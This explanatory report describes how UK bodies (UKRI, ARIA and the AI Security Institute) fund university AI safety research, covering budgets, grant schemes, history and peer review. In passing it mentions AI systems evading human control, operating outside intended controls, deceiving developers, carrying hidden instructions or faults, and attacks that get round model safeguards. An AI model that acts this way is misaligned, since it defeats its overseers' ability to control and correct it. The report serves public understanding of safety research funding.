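# UK public funding for university AI safety research: UKRI, ARIA and the AI Security Institute

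## How public research money reaches British universities

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The harm may come from a fault in the system, from misuse, or from the way banks, hospitals and power companies come to depend on it. Since 2023, three kinds of public body have paid UK universities to do this research: the research councils, which belong to the umbrella organisation UK Research and Innovation (UKRI); the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research in many fields; and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a part of central government that tests advanced AI models and also gives grants.

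UKRI, ARIA and the AI Security Institute all spend from the government's research and development budget. Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held most of that budget and decided how much each received.

### Dual support

Universities receive public research money by two routes, a system called dual support. As UKRI's *Our organisation* explains, the research councils give grants for individual projects, while Research England, another part of UKRI, gives block grants to whole institutions. Research England covers only England, and its counterparts, listed in UKRI's *QR funding and the REF*, are the Scottish Funding Council, Medr in Wales and the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland. Research groups in Edinburgh and Oxford can compete for the same project grant, but their universities receive block grants from different bodies.

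England's main block grant for research is quality-related research funding, or QR. Its size depends on the Research Excellence Framework, a periodic national exercise in which expert panels grade the research that universities submit. According to the University of Leeds's guide to the system, institutions use QR for research infrastructure, staff and other strategic initiatives. The government does not earmark the money for a particular purpose, so a university could use it to keep employing an AI safety researcher between grants. That spending would not appear in any list of AI safety awards.

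Researchers compete for project grants, each of which pays for one proposed piece of research for a fixed period. Almost all public funding that can be counted as supporting AI safety research in universities takes this form. Research done on project grants also increases a university's block grant by improving its results in the next assessment. Project grants often pay less than the research costs, and the university has to cover the difference.

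For 2026–27 UKRI has set aside £2,258 million for QR and £815 million for what it calls applicant-led research, meaning grants on subjects that researchers choose themselves. The £815 million understates competitive funding because the councils also award grants on subjects chosen by UKRI or the government. Research grants of both kinds come to more than £6.3 billion over the four years to March 2030. UKRI expects to keep the balance of dual support steady over that period, at around 64p for every £1 it invests through eligible activities.

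### The funders and their budgets

UKRI is by far the largest of the three funders. It contains seven research councils, Research England and Innovate UK, which supports businesses. DSIT (2025) allotted it £9,220 million for 2026–27, rising to £9,986 million in 2029–30, for a total of £38.6 billion over the four years. Ministers set the total and the broad priorities but leave the choice between individual proposals to expert reviewers, a convention called the Haldane principle.

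The most relevant council is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds most British computer science. Its core budget for 2025–26 was £640 million (UKRI, 2025). No equivalent figure exists for later years, because in April 2026 UKRI began to divide most of its money by purpose instead of by council. It now has one "bucket" for curiosity-driven research, one for government and social priorities, one for innovative companies, and a fourth for the people and facilities that support the other three. Only the curiosity-driven bucket has a breakdown by council. EPSRC's share of its applicant-led research is £292 million in 2026–27 and £1,170 million over four years. UKRI warns against comparing such figures with the old budgets.

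Artificial intelligence falls largely outside that share. Where several councils have a strong interest in a field, UKRI now runs a single programme across the organisation, and UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* gives AI as the example. The four-year plan puts £1,133 million into AI under government and social priorities, rising from £143 million to £397 million a year, and another £452 million into AI under support for companies. Neither line has a separate entry for safety, so UKRI's spending on AI safety has to be added up scheme by scheme.

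These allocations may be cut. The October 2026 Budget reduced departments' capital budgets, which include research, by 1 per cent for the three years from 2027–28, on top of an earlier 1 per cent cut over four years. In *The Budget*, an article for the news service Research Agenda, Coe (2026) estimated that UKRI's parent department would probably lose around £1 billion out of £62 billion. If UKRI bore a proportionate share, it would lose a little under 2 per cent of its total. Coe does not expect to learn how the cut will be divided before the 2027 spending review. The government also wants UKRI to concentrate £1 billion on "big bets" in regional clusters, and Coe expects that money to come from the buckets for government priorities and for companies, which contain the AI programme.

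ARIA is much smaller than UKRI and has more freedom, with a high degree of independence by Act of Parliament in what it funds. It recruits specialists as programme directors, who each design a programme around a technical goal and oversee its projects. Board members take no part in funding decisions and do not see the proposals. ARIA's budget was £184 million in 2025–26. DSIT plans to raise it to £220 million in 2026–27 and £400 million by 2029–30, and possibly more if there are good investments to make. AI safety is one of many fields this budget covers.

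AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, both funds AI safety research and does its own. Its staff study the capabilities of advanced models and develop ways to reduce the risks. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech as minister for artificial intelligence, Narayan (2026) said it had over a hundred technical experts. It is closer to ministers than the other two funders because it sits inside a government department rather than at arm's length from one. DSIT budgeted £66 million for it in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from then until 2030, enough to maintain its existing operations.

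Before the 2026 Budget, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), equal to two more years of funding at that rate. The Treasury gave no yearly split. It mentioned testing, research and technical standards, but it is unclear whether any of the money will go to universities.

In July 2026 the government divided DSIT's functions among other departments. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and coordinates policy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation went to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). BIST now sponsors UKRI, meaning it provides UKRI's budget and answers for it to Parliament. UKRI had accounted for 64 per cent of the £15.5 billion that DSIT spent in 2025–26,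 according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026). Most of the AI safety schemes predate the change, so their documents still carry DSIT's name.

### From call to payment

A project grant starts with a call, a public notice that invites proposals on a subject and states who may apply, how much they may request and when proposals are due. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025 to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad, offering between £50,000 and £200,000 per project.

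A computer science lecturer who wants AISI funding to study how attackers get round a language model's safeguards first submits a statement of eligibility and a short expression of interest. AISI allows up to 12 weeks for shortlisting. If the idea is shortlisted, an AISI employee called a research sponsor works with the lecturer on a full application, typically for four to six weeks, and AISI makes a decision within another 12. The project starts within four weeks of the signing of a grant funding agreement. If each stage with a deadline takes the full time allowed, the process lasts 32 to 34 weeks, not counting the time lawyers and administrators need to settle the agreement.

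ARIA helps applicants, which is unusual for a research sponsor. In an ordinary council competition, the applicant writes the whole proposal before the council sends it to other academics for their opinion. ARIA asks for a short concept paper with a rough cost estimate, then a full proposal, and requests a detailed cost breakdown only when it is ready to sign. It checks applicants for conflicts of interest and national security risks along the way, and may call on outside evaluators.

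Before an award, the university's research office does much of the work of calculating the project's full economic cost. This is the whole cost to the university, including the project's share of buildings, administration and academics' time. Many universities calculate it by a common method, the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC). Applicants to UKRI must show the full figure even though UKRI usually pays only 80 per cent of it, whereas ARIA pays 100 per cent of eligible costs.

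A grant covers some or all of the cost of research that the recipient has proposed, and the recipient makes no profit. A contract buys a specified piece of work, and the price may include a profit. ARIA normally gives universities grants for academic research, although a university unit that does commercial research for clients would count as a business for that part of its work.

Public research money goes to the university rather than the individual academic. The university employs the research staff, buys the equipment and accounts for the spending. ARIA therefore will not complete an award without the consent of the academic's employer, although it will accept a proposal before the employer has agreed to it. Similarly, doctoral students cannot apply directly to UKRI for money and have to go through the university where they want to study.

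Some funders also pay in arrears, so the university pays salaries first and recovers the money afterwards. The Challenge Fund pays at the end of the project, once AISI has approved a final evaluation report, though it will consider part payments at agreed milestones. ARIA normally pays every three months for costs that the university has already paid and can prove. This is routine for a large university, but a small non-profit with little cash may find it harder to cover the costs of a £200,000 project for a year.

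### Alignment, assurance, security and systemic safety

Funders describe what they pay for in several overlapping terms, and "AI safety" can cover any of them.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. For example, they might train a language model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, then test whether it still does so when a confident guess would score higher.

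Assurance is evidence or proof that a system meets a stated requirement in the setting where people will use it. For instance, engineers might want to show that software controlling part of an electricity grid will never let the voltage leave a safe range. They could run many tests, or they could attempt formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that the system satisfies a precise specification. The proof covers only what the specification contains, so even with a sound proof, the grid may be unsafe if the engineers have left out a danger.

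Security research covers attacks on AI systems, such as attempts to remove a model's safeguards, and attacks that people carry out using AI. The lecturer's project on safeguards falls into this category.

AISI uses the term "systemic safety" to mean protecting the institutions and infrastructure in which organisations deploy AI, rather than making the model itself safe. For example, researchers might simulate a financial market in which many firms trade on the advice of the same model, to find out whether they would all sell at once. Such a sell-off could crash the market even if every copy of the model worked as its makers intended.

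The boundaries between security, alignment and assurance research are loose. A method for detecting hidden instructions inside a model could count as security if an attacker planted them, alignment if they arose in training, and assurance if a hospital wanted the result before buying the product. A scheme's title is therefore a poor guide to the research it supports, and the projects themselves are better evidence.

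The table lists the main schemes and the budgets of the bodies that run them. Each budget covers all of the funder's work, of which AI safety in universities is only a part, and does not reflect the cuts of October 2026.

| Funder | Budget, 2025–26 | Budget, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | AI safety schemes open to universities | What an award pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI, including EPSRC | £8,811m | £38,586m | Programmes on trustworthy and responsible AI; doctoral centres, fellowships and research labs | Usually 80% of full economic cost |
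| ARIA | £184m | £1,220m | Safeguarded AI | 100% of eligible costs |
| AISI | £66m | £240m, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | Systemic Safety Grants (announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024; 20 projects) | Set by the terms of the call |
| AISI | As above | As above | Challenge Fund (opened 5 March 2025) | £50,000 to £200,000 per project |
| AISI | As above | As above | The Alignment Project | Set by the terms of the call |

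## From the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million but no announced plans for university grants. Since then, governments under three prime ministers have changed its name, its remit and its place in Whitehall. It has offered grants to outside researchers since May 2024, but the sums are small compared with its budget.

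### The Taskforce of 2023

On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data so that people can use them for many different tasks. The Taskforce reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and ministers modelled it on the Covid-19 vaccine taskforce.

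Safety was only one of the taskforce's purposes. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers also wanted Britain to have its own capability in foundation models, and companies and public services to adopt the technology widely. They expected people to adopt it more readily if it was safe and reliable. The £100 million was to pay for infrastructure, including computing, and for AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers did not mention research grants.

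Safety became more prominent over the next few months. In June the government made the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth connected the job with the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain was about to host. Sunak also met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to that meeting. In it, Sunak recalled that the speed of progress had surprised even the company heads.

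It is unclear how much of the £100 million the government spent on its own staff and equipment. Universities probably received little or none of it as grants, since the plans for the Taskforce included no grant scheme, and the AI Security Institute describes the grant scheme it announced in May 2024 as the first it delivered. The Taskforce could still have paid academics through contracts or brought them in on secondment.

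### From Bletchley to Seoul

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It took over the Taskforce's work, and its main job was to test the most advanced AI models. Testing models before their release requires engineers, powerful computers and confidential access to companies' systems, which is a reason to employ researchers directly instead of giving grants to universities.

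The next large sum for AI research outside government went to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and had little to do with safety. In the March 2024 Budget, the Chancellor gave the institute another £50 million over five years, doubling its total to £100 million. The UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* lists health, the environment, sustainability, and defence and security as the fields the institute would work on.

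AISI made its first funding offer to university safety researchers on 22 May 2024. At the Seoul summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced up to £8.5 million for research on systemic safety. She said that AISI could now test models and that the next phase was to make AI safe across society. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* suggested, as an example, research on how social media platforms could limit the spread of fake images, rather than on the models that generate them.

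UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute were partners in the scheme. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, joined AISI on secondment to lead the scheme with Christopher Summerfield, one of AISI's research directors. Applicants had to be in the UK but could come from any discipline. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) allowed businesses, civil society organisations and parts of government, as well as universities, to host a project.

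The government promised to fund around 20 exploratory projects through these grants, and AISI selected 20. The government also promised to invite bids for larger projects, so that the most promising ideas could become longer-term research. There is less evidence of this second stage. When AISI opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025, its grants page listed the systemic scheme as closed and mentioned no further round. The £8.5 million was a maximum, and the government did not say how it would divide the money between the small and larger grants. If the larger grants never followed, the scheme may have cost much less than £8.5 million.

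### The change of government

Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Two years later it had not introduced this regulation, and Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, urged a government led by Andy Burnham to do so. Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026.

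The new Labour government kept AISI and went ahead with the systemic safety grants, but in August 2024 it shelved an exascale supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second) planned for the University of Edinburgh. In the March 2023 Budget, Sunak's government had promised around £900 million for the supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a set of computers for AI researchers.

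### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, an investor who chaired ARIA and had advised ministers on the Taskforce in 2023. The plan was mainly about economic growth. It covered computing, data, skills and support for British AI companies, and had a chapter on adoption. Clifford wanted public services to look for useful AI products, try them on a small scale and quickly expand the ones that worked.

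Safety research had a smaller place in the plan. Clifford recommended that the government continue to support and expand AISI, including its research on model testing, the foundations of safety and society's resilience. He also recommended investing in new assurance tools, partly by expanding the systemic safety grants announced in Seoul.

In Seoul, ministers had offered the grants mainly to protect society from the risks of AI. The Action Plan's reason for expanding them was also to increase trust, so that more organisations would use AI. The same project could serve both purposes. For example, a method for checking a hospital's diagnostic software might protect patients and also persuade other hospitals to buy the software. But a funder that mainly wants adoption has less reason to pay for research on models that nobody has built yet, which includes much alignment research.

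AISI's next grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, was a new competition with its own rules rather than an expansion of the systemic safety grants. It covered some of the same topics, including AI failures in finance, healthcare and energy, and in that sense the government followed part of the recommendation.

### The new name

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better matched the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

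All of Kyle's examples involve people using AI to do harm, rather than models acting against their developers' intentions. Critics worried that research on this second problem would lose support, but AISI continued it. In July 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, described AISI's remit broadly as studying the risks of advanced AI, their possible effects and ways to reduce them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a later written answer, stated more specifically that AISI was studying whether models could evade human control and how inclined they were to take "misaligned actions", meaning actions that conflict with what people want from them.

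The new name affected how ministers described grants to universities. AISI opened the £5 million Challenge Fund less than three weeks after Kyle's speech. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the fund's aims as national security, public confidence and wider adoption of AI across the economy. At the maximum award of £200,000, the fund would pay for 25 projects.

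The government announced the Alignment Project in the summer of 2025 and awarded its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. By then over £27 million was available. About a year after dropping "safety" from its name, AISI was running an alignment scheme with a headline budget twice that of its other two grant schemes combined, although much of the money came from partners.

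### The 2025 Spending Review

The June 2025 spending review, which set government departments' budgets for several years, included £2 billion to carry out the Action Plan in full. AISI was to receive £240 million of this, or 12 per cent. By comparison, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit, which the government later backed to invest in British AI companies.

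The £240 million was for four years, from April 2026 to March 2030. That is a large sum for a research institute, but at £60 million a year it was 9 per cent less than the £66 million budgeted for 2025–26, and inflation would reduce its value further each year. Clifford had asked the government to support and grow AISI, but the settlement only supported it and did not allow it to grow. DSIT described its four-year figures as a guide and kept the right to move money between years or take it from programmes that underspent.

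ARIA did much better. Its first budget was £800 million over five years, and Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* reports that the review gave it at least £1 billion over four. DSIT later raised the planned total to £1.22 billion. ARIA's budget was a little under three times AISI's in 2025–26, and under these plans it would be almost seven times as large by 2029–30. The difference matters to universities because ARIA gives most of its money to outside teams, whereas AISI also has to pay for its own researchers and tests. If costs rise while its budget stays flat, AISI would have to choose between spending on staff and spending on grants.

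In the Spending Review, the government also revived the Edinburgh supercomputer, at a cost of up to £750 million, and promised to make the AI Research Resource 20 times larger.

### The Cabinet Office and the 2026 Budget

When Burnham's government broke up DSIT in July 2026, AISI and UKRI went to different departments. Until then one secretary of state had been responsible for both bodies, which had worked together on the systemic safety grants. A joint scheme now needs the agreement of two departments.

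Members of the House of Lords worried about the disruption. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the independent peer Lionel Tarassenko estimated that a reorganised body takes 12 months to settle, about as long as AI companies take to produce three generations of leading models. He wanted an assurance that AISI would not lose momentum. Ruth Anderson, who answered for the government, said that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would now attend Cabinet. She also confirmed UKRI's £9.22 billion budget, but the article reports no equivalent promise for AISI.

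The move to the Cabinet Office brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister. Burnham's government also created an AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 Taskforce, at the centre of government to lead its overall AI strategy. In September Leung, who had been AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser to Starmer, also became the new Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October Narayan gave AISI a significant part in developing a shared understanding of technical standards for AI.

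The October 2026 Budget gave AISI an extra £120 million, increasing its four-year settlement by half, after the Spending Review had left it no room to grow. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing.

The rest of the package was mostly for security. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million. This included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The unit may draw on AISI's research into how models might escape human control, but its own task is to deal with incidents. Another £165 million was for protection against biological threats, and £70 million was for a centre to find weaknesses in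 the computer systems of critical infrastructure. HM Treasury also announced a £25 million challenge fund for outside groups, but it is for AI and cybersecurity "innovators" and is part of a programme to improve Britain's cyber defences.

### How much went to universities

The government has reported AISI's total budget much more clearly than the share AISI passes on in grants. DSIT's plans had a single line for AISI that did not separate salaries, computing and grants. The closest substitute for a breakdown is to compare the budget announcements with the maximum sums for each grant scheme.

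| Announced | Money | Sum | Provision for universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Taskforce, initial funding | £100m | No grant scheme |
| May 2024 | Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £8.5m | 20 projects, also open to businesses, civil society and public bodies |
| March 2025 | Challenge Fund | £5m | Open to universities and non-profits in any country |
| June 2025 | AISI budget, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240m | No separate figure for grants |
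| February 2026 | Alignment Project | Over £27m, from public and private funders | 60 projects in eight countries |
| October 2026 | Addition to AISI's budget | £120m | No separate figure for grants |

The Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund total at most £13.5 million, about a fifth of AISI's 2025–26 budget. The awards run over more than one financial year, so their share of AISI's annual spending is probably lower.

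Public funding for the Alignment Project is harder to count because the project has many supporters. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charitable and private funds, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. UKRI and ARIA are also supporters, so some of the British public money may come from their budgets rather than AISI's.

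The three schemes would come to about £35 million even if British public bodies had paid for everything except OpenAI's contribution. That is just over half of AISI's budget for one year, and the government announced the money over almost two years. The figure for British universities must be lower, because other funders paid for part of the Alignment Project and some of the grants went abroad or to other kinds of organisation. Most of AISI's money has therefore almost certainly stayed in government or gone to its suppliers, although the exact proportion is unknown.

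Universities do get something from the rest. AISI employs former academics, tests models that most universities cannot access, and assigns researchers to help applicants improve their proposals. But a university cannot use any of this to pay a doctoral student or keep a research group together.

### Access to computing

Some support for universities comes as time on powerful computers. A research group may need hundreds of specialised chips for several weeks to train a language model with a hidden fault and test its methods for detecting the fault. A £200,000 grant would not last long if it had to cover both chip rental and a researcher's salary.

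Academic safety researchers get access to computing mainly through AISI's grants and through national machines that serve researchers in many fields. The Alignment Project offers computing access along with money, while the Challenge Fund may provide it case by case. DSIT reported that Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer at the University of Bristol and part of the AI Research Resource, launched in July 2025.

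The Edinburgh supercomputer should add to this, since the government has promised access to scientists in all UK universities, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Safety researchers will have to share it with scientists in other fields, such as climate modelling and drug design, so the benefit to them will depend on how many hours their projects are allotted.

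## UKRI programmes on trustworthy and responsible AI

UKRI was funding university research related to AI safety four years before AISI announced its first grants. Its two large programmes on the subject are Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS), which began in 2020, and Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), which began in 2023. Sarvapali Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Southampton, has led both. Academics can also propose their own projects to EPSRC, the engineering and physical sciences council, which has no budget reserved for AI safety.

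### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions with little human control, such as a self-driving car. TAS started two years before the release of ChatGPT, and most of its projects dealt with robots and vehicles rather than language models.

UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* justifies the £33 million programme on the grounds that people will benefit from autonomous systems only if they trust them. It says engineers therefore have to design and test the systems to work reliably and to suit their legal, ethical and social setting. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* cites genetically modified crops and fracking as examples of how strongly public opinion can affect an industry.

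UKRI wanted autonomous systems to be both safe and accepted by the public. These goals can conflict. Patients might trust a friendly hospital robot even if it often made mistakes, and research into likeable robots would then increase this misplaced trust.

The money went to a central hub and to research groups called nodes. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* puts the hub's budget at £11.7 million, including £4 million for small "pump-priming" awards to try out new ideas. UKRI planned seven nodes at £3 million each, bringing the planned total to £32.7 million. Southampton led the hub, and researchers at King's and the University of Nottingham held senior posts in it. The hub ran from September 2020 to August 2024, according to King's College London. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists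 BAE Systems, the BBC and Microsoft Research among the hub's more than 60 partners.

UKRI announced six of the nodes in 2020:

| Node | Lead university |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | York |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Leicester |
| Security | Lancaster |

Most nodes combined technical and social research. According to the University of York's *UKRI trustworthy autonomous systems node in resilience*, the resilience node included engineers, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists from five universities. Researchers at Heriot-Watt studied how people come to trust a machine and how to repair that trust after the machine fails.

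The verifiability node did the most direct research on assurance. Mohammad Mousavi, Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock led it, and Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives its length as 42 months. The researchers wanted to make it easier to check one system in several ways. For example, engineers testing a delivery robot might use a mathematical proof to show that it never enters a closed road, and a simulation to estimate how often it blocks a pavement. Each method normally needs its own description of the robot, and if the descriptions differ, the proof and the simulation may not apply to the same machine.

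The University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* explains that the team responded by defining precise notations that support many kinds of verification. Researchers in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Programme exhibited a framework of this type at the programme's final showcase in March 2024. The programme's catalogue, *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), describes the framework as a quick and easy way to verify complex autonomous systems but gives no test results.

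The pump-priming projects were smaller and more varied. In Kaspar Explains, Farshid Amirabdollahian's group at the University of Hertfordshire studied whether a robot could help autistic children by giving causal explanations. The robot might explain, for instance, that it cannot see a toy because a box is in the way. The showcase presented the project as one of the programme's successes, again without reporting a measured effect on the children.

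Other exhibits included a robot-assisted system for assessing patients in accident and emergency departments, which University of York researchers developed with a local hospital trust. Failures in that system could harm people. The connection to safety is weaker for the jazz quartet in which AI systems played piano, bass and drums. TAS therefore spent less than £33 million on AI safety, though the published budgets do not show how much less.

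### Responsible AI UK

In June 2023 the government announced £31 million for a consortium led by the University of Southampton. The consortium aims to create a British and international "ecosystem" for responsible and trustworthy AI, with research across universities, businesses and the public sector (UK government, *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*). King's College London received £5 million of the money, according to its announcement, *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023).

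Ramchurn wanted a broader approach than most earlier research had taken. In The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop ‘trustworthy’ AI*, he said that researchers usually treated trustworthy AI as a technical matter and tested it in well-defined settings. A model that passes such tests can still cause harm if, for example, a busy official accepts its advice without reading the warnings.

RAi UK now puts UKRI's investment at £35 million. The increase is probably the £4 million UKRI provided for projects on the responsible use of AI in particular settings (University of Southampton, 2024). RAi UK has put over £17 million, about half the total, into projects. It also runs training, events and policy work.

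The largest awards are for three "keystone" projects, which share £10.5 million. UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* invited groups of researchers from any discipline to propose work on one strategic theme. Projects had to start by 1 May 2024 and could last up to 48 months, so some could run until the end of April 2028.

One keystone project, PROBabLE Futures, received nearly £3.5 million to study AI in policing and the courts. Its leader, Marion Oswald of Northumbria University, said in a press release distributed by Public (2024) that the main problem is that AI tools can use data from one part of the justice system to produce results that change someone's life in another. For example, police might use a program that estimates the chance that two photographs show the same person. A detective may know the estimate is rough, but a court that sees only the word "match" could treat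 it as a fact.

By 2025 Oswald's team was using its research to advise Parliament. It submitted evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for an inquiry into AI regulation, according to RAi UK (2025). RAi UK sent a separate response, and one of its researchers gave evidence in person.

Another keystone project, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies, develops ways for people to check AI systems for harm. In a participatory audit, the people a system affects help look for its faults. For example, patients testing a medical chatbot might notice a problem that a software engineer could easily miss, such as accurate advice that is useless to someone without a car.

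The RAi UK consortium has published policy papers from its own research, including one in July 2025 with partners in India, Indonesia, Africa and South America. The researchers concluded that poorer countries should not simply copy AI rules from richer ones, because those rules do not address their needs. They also found that the concentration of AI development in a few places was worsening existing inequalities.

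RAi UK's smaller awards have paid for school resources on generative AI, research on how people respond to robots in public, and fellowships for researchers who want to start businesses. One fellow is developing an AI system to help with banana processing.

By August 2025 the programme had recorded 157 publications, 432 public engagement activities and 36 influences on policy. It estimated that its researchers had won at least £3 million in further grants, less than a tenth of UKRI's investment. These figures measure the researchers' activity, not its effect on the safety of AI systems.

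### Grants that academics propose themselves

A researcher whose idea does not fit a special programme can apply to EPSRC for an ordinary research grant. A computer scientist might do this to study interpretability, which is how a model's internal calculations produce its answers.

In *EPSRC update* (Harman, 2026), EPSRC's head of mathematical sciences gave the usual sizes of these grants in mathematics. The table compares those sizes with awards from the two programmes. Computing grants come from a different EPSRC budget, so their sizes may differ.

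| Award | Usual size | Length |
|---|---|---|
| TAS hub | £11.7m | 4 years |
| TAS node | £3m | 42 months for verifiability |
| RAi UK keystone project | About £3.5m | Up to 48 months |
| EPSRC programme grant | £3m to £4m | 4 to 6 years |
| EPSRC standard grant | £300,000 to £1.2m | 3 years or more |
| EPSRC New Investigator Award | £300,000 to £500,000 | 3 years or more |
| EPSRC small grant | £50,000 to £100,000 | 1 year |

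In July 2024, EPSRC was supporting 1,585 standard grants across all its subjects, worth £2.01 billion in total and nearly £1.3 million each on average. Its 305 New Investigator Awards, for early-career academics, averaged about £357,000. An award of that size could pay for a postdoctoral researcher for three years and some of the lead academic's time.

It is unclear how much of this supports AI safety, because EPSRC groups the grants by scheme rather than by purpose. Some of the research certainly overlaps with AI safety. For example, before joining TAS, Amirabdollahian worked on an EPSRC project called Trustworthy Robotic Assistants. But academics may describe similar research as verification, machine learning or robotics, so the total could vary greatly depending on which grants are counted.

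The standard grants alone are worth about 30 times as much as the TAS and RAi UK programmes combined. If 3 per cent of that money went to AI safety research, that would be £60 million, almost as much as the two programmes together.

### How peer review works

EPSRC chooses between proposals by peer review. Academics can apply for most of its standard grants at any time. EPSRC sends each proposal to experts in the field for written comments, then passes the stronger ones to a panel, which ranks them. UKRI planned to hold the panels about four times a year, with separate panels for engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences.

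An interpretability proposal would normally go to the computing panel, where it might compete with research on wireless networks or databases. EPSRC's *How we allocate our research budget* explains that EPSRC divides money between panels according to proposal quality, demand and available funds. A strong set of safety proposals could therefore win several grants in one round and none in the next.

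Peer review favours proposals that convince several specialists. This helps exclude projects with obvious errors or unrealistic plans, but it can also count against unusual ideas, particularly in a new field where few reviewers know the methods. A project on how future models might deceive their developers could seem important to one reviewer and speculative to another. If the panel can fund only a quarter of the proposals, one sceptical review may be enough for the project to be rejected.

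Low success rates make this problem worse, because panels have to reject many good proposals and may prefer those that raise the fewest doubts. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether this is happening. A fair test would be to compare the results of funded projects with those of rejected projects that found money elsewhere.

The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that UKRI intends to take high risks where the rewards could also be high. But UKRI evidently thinks its methods could do more to encourage this. In *Our objectives and key results 2026-2027* (2026), it promised to reform many applicant-led programmes to allow "intellectual risk-taking". It plans to publish guidance by January 2027 that will let assessors give separate weight to novelty and excellence.

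### Decision times and success rates

The evidence that the process is slow is stronger. In 2025–26 the median time to a decision was 194.5 days for applicant-led research and 127 days for calls on subjects that UKRI had chosen.

AISI's Challenge Fund allowed 28 to 30 weeks (196 to 210 days) from an expression of interest to a decision. UKRI's median for applicant-led grants is just under 196 days, but AISI's total includes time to write the full application. If AI companies produce three generations of leading models a year, as Lionel Tarassenko estimated, the model a researcher proposes to study could be out of date before the project starts.

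Some decisions take far longer than the median. Times Higher Education's *Stay realistic on research grant prospects, UK universities urged* describes a social science grant round that closed in May 2023. The council did not assess the applications until July 2024, and it funded 29 of the 335 applicants. This was an extreme case from a different council, but social scientists who study the effects of AI may apply there.

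A shortage of reviewers is one cause of delay. Harman called finding enough reviewers one of the biggest challenges, and asked academics to reply quickly even when declining. EPSRC also forbids reviewers to use generative AI, even to improve their wording.

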